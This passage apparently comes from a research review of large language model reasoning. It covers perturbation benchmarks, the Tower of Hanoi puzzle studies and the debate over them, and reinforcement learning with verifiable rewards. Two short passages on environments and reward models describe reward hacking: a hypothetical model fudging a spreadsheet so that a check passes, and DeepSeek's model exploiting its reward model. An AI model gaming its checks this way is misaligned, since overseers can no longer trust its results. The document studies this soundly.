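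In these experiments, the models seemed unable to reason partly because their training examples gave the answers without the steps. No number of such examples would have been enough. But leading models don't start from random parameters, and their pretraining text includes many worked solutions, so the proof doesn't establish whether they can discover useful steps when training rewards only correct answers. Answering that question requires experiments with reinforcement learning.

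A model that has learned to write steps may still not write them reliably. He and colleagues gave their 60-arrangement problem, described in words, to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight, although a correct chain needs only one short step per move. The theorems about chains of thought show that suitable parameters exist, but not how many worked examples a model needs to learn them.

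## Controlled tests of logical reasoning

Only experiments can show how well a trained model reasons. Ordinary test scores are poor evidence, because the test questions or similar ones may have appeared in the training text. Researchers therefore keep a problem's logic fixed and change its wording, which shouldn't affect the answer, or make the problem longer, so that the model has to repeat the same kind of step more often.

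### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example from earlier work. If Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, how old is Jessica now? A language model correctly answered 24, but failed when the question also included the fact that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. This doesn't change the answer, but it implies that Claire's father was 14 when she was born, so a person might also suspect a trick.

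In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made such changes systematically. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 versions of the 100-question set, and each question needed the same steps in every version. They tested 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o and o1-preview, then among OpenAI's best.

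The gap between a model's best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered performance more than changing the names. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the typical variant, possibly because the originals had leaked into their training data, although GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't had the largest effect, lowering performance by up to 65%, and putting several worked examples of the same question in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

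The gaps between sets only weakly support this. If a model had an 80% chance of answering any given variant correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 sets would typically beat the worst by about 18 points. Random errors could therefore explain gaps of 12 to 15 points, but not the effect of the irrelevant clause, since they would be just as common without it.

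*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) adds that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints as well as its surface. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping the new numbers close to the original ranges. Later tests are stricter. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems that differ only in the characters' names or in details such as "60%" versus "60 percent". *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) keeps the numbers and the answer fixed while adding increasing amounts of rewording, distraction or padding.

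The 65% figure describes models from 2024, and some evidence suggests that larger models are less fragile. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested 13 models by inserting errors into their chains of thought. Wrong arithmetic lowered accuracy by 50–60% in models with 3 billion parameters, but by only 5–10% in models with more than 100 billion. Errors in converting units still lowered accuracy by 5–10% in mid-sized models, while unnecessary steps did little harm at any size.

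### Longer versions of the same puzzle

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri, Lu and colleagues, was an early study of multi-step problems. In one of its tasks, the model picks numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without using two neighbours. For example, the best choice from 5, 6, 5 is the two fives. A longer list requires more comparisons of the same kind. Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a graph of intermediate calculations. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues' summary, whole sections of these graphs appeared in the training data much more often for correct answers than for incorrect ones. This suggests that the models of 2023 partly reused sequences of calculations from training instead of working through each problem step by step.

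Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran the best-known study of puzzle length, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and varied each puzzle's difficulty by changing the number of pieces.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of *n* discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player first moves the *n* − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc to the third peg and puts the others back on top of it. If *n* − 1 discs take *M* moves, then *n* discs take 2*M* + 1. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and *n* take 2ⁿ − 1, so ten discs take 1,023.

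In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks into a given order.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
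| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and the whole answer counted as wrong if it included one illegal move.

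On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium size, and both failed completely on the largest ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which they failed, they wrote shorter ones, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

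They also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was a complete recipe, so the models failed to carry out a procedure they had been given. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the algorithm printed in the paper only tells the model to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, which leaves the model to do the whole search.

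The sudden collapse is partly due to each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubling the number of moves, so that a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with five discs 73% of the time, with seven discs 28% of the time and with eight discs 8% of the time. With ten discs, it would succeed about three times in 100,000.

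*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. Its experiments used ten discs with shuffled labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and asked for only the first part of the move list. Accuracy collapsed as the list grew longer, following the curve that an accumulation of small random errors would produce.

However, a constant error rate doesn't explain all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve discs. It also solved the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed on River Crossing puzzles that needed only 11.

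### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed these failures on the design of the experiments. (Lawsen says Claude Opus did most of the writing.) One objection was that the models had run out of tokens. Writing a move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit allows twelve discs but not thirteen. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the towers of more than twelve discs. But eight discs need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

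Lawsen's revised argument is that the models chose to stop early, and in one replication a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes at around move 40 of 255 for eight discs, and that making an illegal move is not the same as cutting the answer short. *Lost in Context* (2026) suggests that the explanation depends on the model. It attributes 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on the Tower of Hanoi, and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, to "context anxiety", roughly a tendency to stop work while there is still room to continue. The share was only 11% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper attributes their other failures to a lack of capability. Lawsen may therefore have been partly right about two of the models in Apple's study.

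*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs upward. This is evidence against output length as the cause, but accumulated errors could still explain the failure, because the model had to make all 255 moves for eight discs correctly.

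Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. When the boat holds three people, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, yet the first version of the Apple study counted these cases as failures. This objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now report only smaller puzzles. They point out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle.

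Not all models of the time failed this way. In ten attempts at each size, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The hundred-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but the solution is simple: one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has very few solutions and no such pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

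Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could work one out, because programs for the puzzle are standard teaching examples and, as Shojaee and colleagues say, probably appear in the training data.

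The objections about output limits therefore do not undermine the Apple study's evidence of unreliable execution, at least for towers of up to twelve discs. The study's broader claim about a fundamental limit on reasoning is harder to defend, because a model can have a correct method and still make mistakes in a long calculation.

### Tests on later models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) extended the Apple design to nine puzzles. Of the six models tested, GPT-5 Pro did best, with about 80% of its answers correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with over 70%. These two solved many of the harder River Crossing puzzles that the other models failed. GPT-5 Pro also passed all six levels of a test in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. But it failed the Tower of Hanoi at the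 fourth level, and every model failed almost all the Sudoku puzzles. Some of these failures may not be failures of logic, because the checker also rejected any answer with a formatting error.

Utsho and colleagues assumed that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so they took a sudden collapse as evidence of pattern matching. But small, constant errors can produce a sudden collapse even when the algorithm is right, as the Tower of Hanoi shows.

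Later in 2026, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on randomly generated problems, so the answers are very unlikely to have been in any training data.

Each problem has a hidden rule with many terms. A term names three of twelve bits and is "on" when all three are 1. Each row of data lists the twelve bits, the terms that apply to that row, and a label, which is 1 if an odd number of those terms are on. The model receives the first terms of the rule and 32 rows, and must find the next term from 220 possibilities. For each row, it must work out how many of the known terms that apply are on, then use the label to tell whether the unknown term is on. About half the known terms apply to each row, so 15 known terms require about 240 small checks across the 32 rows, and 255 require about 4,100.

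| Known terms | Small checks needed | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 240 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | About 2,000 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | About 4,100 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The accuracy of 2026 models therefore still collapses as problems get longer when the models have to do all the work in text. But they could get these scores even if they were very accurate on each step. If one wrong check spoiled the answer, a model that got 99.9% of its checks right would succeed 13% of the time with 127 known terms and less than 2% of the time with 255.

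Both models solved nearly every problem when they could write and run code. The training data probably doesn't contain a standard program for this task, so this result avoids the main weakness of Lawsen's test. Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from having a program or from running it. They let two smaller Qwen3 models solve one step with code, then left the program in view but stopped the models from running it. Accuracy on the next step was below 1%.

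Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on principle. They compared a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam meant to test understanding. That is a fair reason to test models without tools. But a model that can write and run a correct program can get around this particular weakness, which matters if the question is whether poor logic limits what AI systems can do. Writing a program helps less with arguments that nobody knows how to turn into one.

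### Retrieved answers and learned procedures

Success is also ambiguous, because a model may do well on a puzzle because it closely resembles problems in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this as a reason models managed long Tower of Hanoi solutions but failed on short River Crossing ones, which are probably rarer on the web. Mirzadeh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Razeghi and others that found a correlation between how often items appear in training data and how well models do on them.

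Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified which pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and the study covered 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text.

The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, as one would expect if each answer came from text that mentioned that fact. For mathematical problems of the same kind, a document often had a similar influence on many of the questions. The most influential documents often showed how to get a solution, using a formula or code. For instance, a page that explains how to find the slope of a line could help with any pair of points, whether or not it contained the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude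 that the models' approach is "unlike retrieval" and closer to a general strategy drawn from many worked procedures.

This finding is evidence against the view that models only look up stored answers, but the problems were simple and the sample of text was small. By the Chinchilla ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters would train on about 140 billion tokens, 56 times as many as the researchers searched, so the exact answers could have been in text they didn't search. The finding is also compatible with *Faith and Fate*, because a model may learn a procedure from its training text and still carry it out more reliably on numbers and sequences of steps that appeared there often.

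Later experiments tested the effect of procedures directly by adding them to the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) first trained transformers on sequences generated by simple algorithms, and found that different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), briefly training models on such abstract data improved their later pretraining on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The abstract data contain no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from the operations they demonstrate. This fits Muennighoff's finding that adding code to the training text improved performance on simple reasoning puzzles. These results also suggest that some reasoning failures come from a lack of text that demonstrates procedures, which developers can generate with ordinary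 programs.

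## Experiments on training models to reason

Developers can write programs that generate worked procedures, or they can let a model find its own through practice. The usual method of practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides the reward. If practice alone produces sound reasoning, then weak reasoning is largely due to a shortage of suitable problems. Abbe and colleagues proved that rewarding only correct answers fails on certain puzzles when a model starts from random parameters, so the outcome may depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

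### How the training works

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward *r*, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then calculates the advantage of each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

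A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative advantage. Two safeguards limit how much each update changes the model and how far the model drifts from an earlier version.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

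The method doesn't identify which steps made an attempt succeed, so it also rewards any pointless or invalid step in a correct attempt. The failed attempts help to correct this. If such a step appears in one of the two correct attempts and five of the six wrong ones, its advantages add up to about −1.2, and the model becomes less likely to write it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared GRPO with a simpler method that trains the model to copy only its correct attempts. With the simpler method, the model improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts.

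If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups of eight when the model solves a problem half the time, but in 92% when it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts. The Believer in Patel's dialogue hoped to build on such rare successes, and GRPO can learn from them, but it wastes most of the computation.

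Developers therefore look for problems of suitable difficulty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from Nvidia, describes dropping problems that the model always or never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, with the number of attempts held equal, training on problems of medium difficulty gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks in all three models tested. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when some of their attempts earn a reward.

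### Learning without worked solutions

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 with GRPO alone, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. The rewards came from simple rules that checked final answers, ran code against test cases and required a fixed format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one.

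The model also wrote longer answers during training, and checked and revised its work more often. Both length and accuracy jumped after 8,200 training steps, when DeepSeek raised the limit on each answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. These increases fit the theorems about chains of thought, although longer answers may also help by giving the model room to try several methods.

R1-Zero therefore didn't need human-written solutions for this stage, but it did need data. The run had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through its questions about 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions with checkable answers. Its base model had also been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which must have included many worked solutions.

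R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek later added about 800,000 examples, many of them the best of the model's own answers.

### New ability or better use of old ability

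A large gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned to do anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning mostly had not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%, because 256 attempts will usually include a success. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets.

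Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, models trained to reason did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

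Lucky guesses are a serious concern with so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rare successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 questions in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The results for programming were similar, and guesswork is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

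In the same study, distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve. Because practice had not done so, this result suggests that the base model lacked suitable data more than the capacity to reason.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a model's answers account for the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", with no other change, recovered 35% of the gain.

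The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps and went wrong at a few decisions, but those decisions may be much of what people mean by reasoning. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues replaced the later borrowed tokens with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", they did not reproduce the full benefit.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short, and they left open whether longer training would overtake the base model. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and others, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can solve some problems that the base model can't, even with extensive sampling. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* describes a similarly long training run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These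 gains were measured with a single attempt, so they don't settle the dispute. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable parts of a problem can teach a model to produce long solutions that the base model never produced. This is plausible because raising accuracy per step from 50% to 90% raises the chance of completing a twenty-step solution from about one in a million to 12%. No realistic number of attempts would have revealed this ability in the base model, though one could say it was there all along because the chance was never zero.

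### Experiments that control what the model has read

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary models because outsiders don't know what text those models were pretrained on. So several teams have trained small models from scratch on artificial data.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems of this length improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems longer than any in pretraining. It was much less effective on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.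 Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right about different problems. The standard benchmarks cover familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where the base model has little left to learn.

The same study varied the setting of the stories, since the same arithmetic can describe animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When 0.1% or less of the pretraining data used the second setting, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. With 1%, it succeeded even on stories with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting needed only two.

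Models may also need examples of how to combine skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The models did each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qu gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations, then trained every copy with GRPO on problems with two to four operations. The table gives accuracy with one attempt, before and after GRPO.

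| Combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 0% | 0% to 47.6% | 0% to 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% to 45.2% | 54.8% to 97.9% | 4.6% to 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% to 98.8% | 96.0% to 98.9% | 19.2% to 86.8% |

Without combined examples, no model solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, and only one of the three, Gemma, learned from practice. Qu found that before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start learning.

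*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result with chains of algebra problems. Models that had seen two-part chains learned through practice to solve chains of three to five parts, while models that had seen only single problems didn't improve. This conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and others, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had learned separately. Gemma's rare successes may explain the conflict, because reinforcement learning can reward a model that occasionally combines two skills by chance.

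The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new procedures comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues. Their model learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts by merging several rules into one valid step. Its pretraining data contained no examples of such merging.

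They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. At the four levels where working one step at a time exceeded the token limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although the training had never required it. The token limit widens the gap between the two models, since the starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that it had room to simplify one step at a time. The model gained a more efficient method for problems whose individual steps it already knew.

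Pretraining still determined whether the shortcuts appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues made two pretraining sets with the same share of simplifying steps, but in one set these steps more often came one after another. Only that set prepared the model to find shortcuts readily. The difference therefore came from whether the data showed a sustained procedure, not from the quantity of relevant examples.

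Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to a model with 1 billion parameters at many points during its pretraining. When the model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, though some runs at this early stage failed. Reinforcement learning directly on the base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model first learned to copy worked solutions, later reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They concluded that copying solutions, not reinforcement learning itself, causes the narrowing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also trained base models directly in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing, although they allowed many more than 32 attempts and some of the crossovers appeared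 only at those higher numbers.

Bansal and colleagues also compared two ways of preparing a model for harder mathematics problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original 50 billion increased pretraining compute by about 20% and substantially increased the gain from practice. Making the model four times larger took about four times the original compute and raised accuracy before practice, but hardly changed the gain. Here, a lack of suitable data limited the gain more than model size did.

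### One example and random rewards

Training a model to reason may take surprisingly few problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), by Wang and others, uses only one. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem built to combine several subjects worked even better, and the method beat training on larger data sets.

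One practice problem cannot contain all the mathematics that these tests require, let alone the chemistry. The model must have learned this knowledge earlier, and practice must have made the model use it more often. Such results are good evidence that a shortage of practice problems was not the main limit on scores in these tests, but they provide little evidence about skills that the model did not learn in pretraining.

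A 2025 experiment by Shao and others gives a reason to be more careful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random, whether or not they were correct. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

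Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from somewhere else. The review sets out three explanations:

- The safeguard that limits each update may favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
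- The effect may depend on how strong the model already is, since the bias from the safeguard seems too small to teach anything and some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the prompt also matters. Training a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens produced sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings.

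Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but a model's gain on an old benchmark that it may have trained on doesn't show that the rewards taught it anything. The one-problem results would be more convincing with a random-reward comparison and a test newer than the model. This objection applies less to the experiments with artificial data, because the researchers controlled which tasks the models trained on.

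### What further gains cost

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and others, measured how performance changes as developers spend more compute on this kind of training. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here *R* is the model's success rate, *R₀* its starting value and *A* the ceiling it approaches. *C* is the compute, *M* the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, getting 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute as getting half of it, and getting 99% takes 99 times as much. In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the later results closely followed the curve that the researchers had fitted to the earlier ones.

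Unlike the power laws for pretraining, this curve has a ceiling that matters in practice. But that ceiling applies only to one model trained in one way. A larger model had a higher ceiling and also did better on AIME problems.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient for leading models. Going by DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems, each of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, so all the marks together amount to less than 0.7 megabytes. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets feedback on every token. Zhang, Neubig and Yue estimate that in their set-up, six attempts at one problem, with up to 2,048 tokens each, take as much compute as pretraining on about 20,000 tokens.

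Ord concluded that the main way left to scale would be to use more compute when running a model. This also requires growth in pretraining compute to have stalled, and earlier in 2025 he had allowed that it might only be slowing. Another reply is that a few bits can improve a model a great deal if they select between skills it already has, as R1-Zero's rise on the AIME suggests. Training also uses compute only once, whereas longer answers use extra compute every time the model is run. And a check can return more than one bit if it gives partial credit or marks each step.

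### Building the tasks

Each problem in these experiments is a simple RL environment, which consists of a task, a setting in which the model can work on it, and a check that scores the result. Nvidia's run used about 136,000 tasks of five kinds. Of these, 40,000 were competition mathematics problems, for which a program compared the final answer with the known one. Another 24,000 were programming problems, scored by the share of tests that the model's code passed. Code that didn't compile or took longer than five seconds scored zero. The code ran in a sandbox, which isolated it so that a crash or a harmful command could not affect the training run.

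Suitable tasks are much easier to obtain in some subjects than in others. Nvidia generated 37,000 logic puzzles with programs that also check the answers, and could have generated many more. For science questions, it started with a collection of 274,000 problems with solutions and kept only 25,000. It first removed those without a usable solution, then those for which GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek-R1's answer disagreed with the published one. The second step removes many faulty questions, but also good questions that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't answer, which may be the most useful for training a stronger model.

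Training environments for professional work are harder still to build. For an AI model to practise building spreadsheet financial models, the example Forethought used, the environment would need realistic accounts, spreadsheet software and a check that accepts every sound forecast. If the check only tested whether the balance sheet balanced, the AI model could learn to type in whatever number made it balance, which researchers call reward hacking. Someone who builds such spreadsheets for a living would know which shortcuts to look for, so the supply of experts limits the construction of environments.

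Rewarding models for correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers can improve their reasoning. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue did this, accuracy on longer arithmetic stories rose by 4 to 5 percentage points and the models made fewer reasoning errors. But every correct step was available from the program that generated the stories. In most professional work, an expert would have to specify what counts as a correct step.

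### Transfer to other fields

Training would need fewer environments if practice in one field improved reasoning in others. The evidence from mathematics is discouraging even for transfer within the subject. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models that had practised skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new kind of solution.

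Programming skills combined more easily in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where models wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After practice, the models could solve variations on the training problems and combine skills they had learned separately, although the gains shrank as the variations became harder. They failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution. The paper suggests that joining two pieces of code is mostly structural, whereas combining mathematical skills can require a new idea.

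The gains in physics, chemistry and biology from a single mathematics problem are more encouraging, but questions in those subjects can also have definite answers and often use mathematics. Fields without automatic checks are a harder test of whether such gains carry over. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, which was trained only on tasks with checkable answers, was limited at writing and at answering open-ended questions. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left their model's scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while training on worked mathematics solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points. Neither result suggests that better mathematical reasoning automatically brings better judgement elsewhere.

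For such fields, DeepSeek used a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers is better. It trained this network on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 to pick the better one. A reward model is easier to exploit than a test of whether code runs, and DeepSeek found that long training against it led to reward hacking. It therefore used these rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, whereas it had trained R1-Zero on checkable problems for 10,400 steps.

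## What the record of leading systems shows

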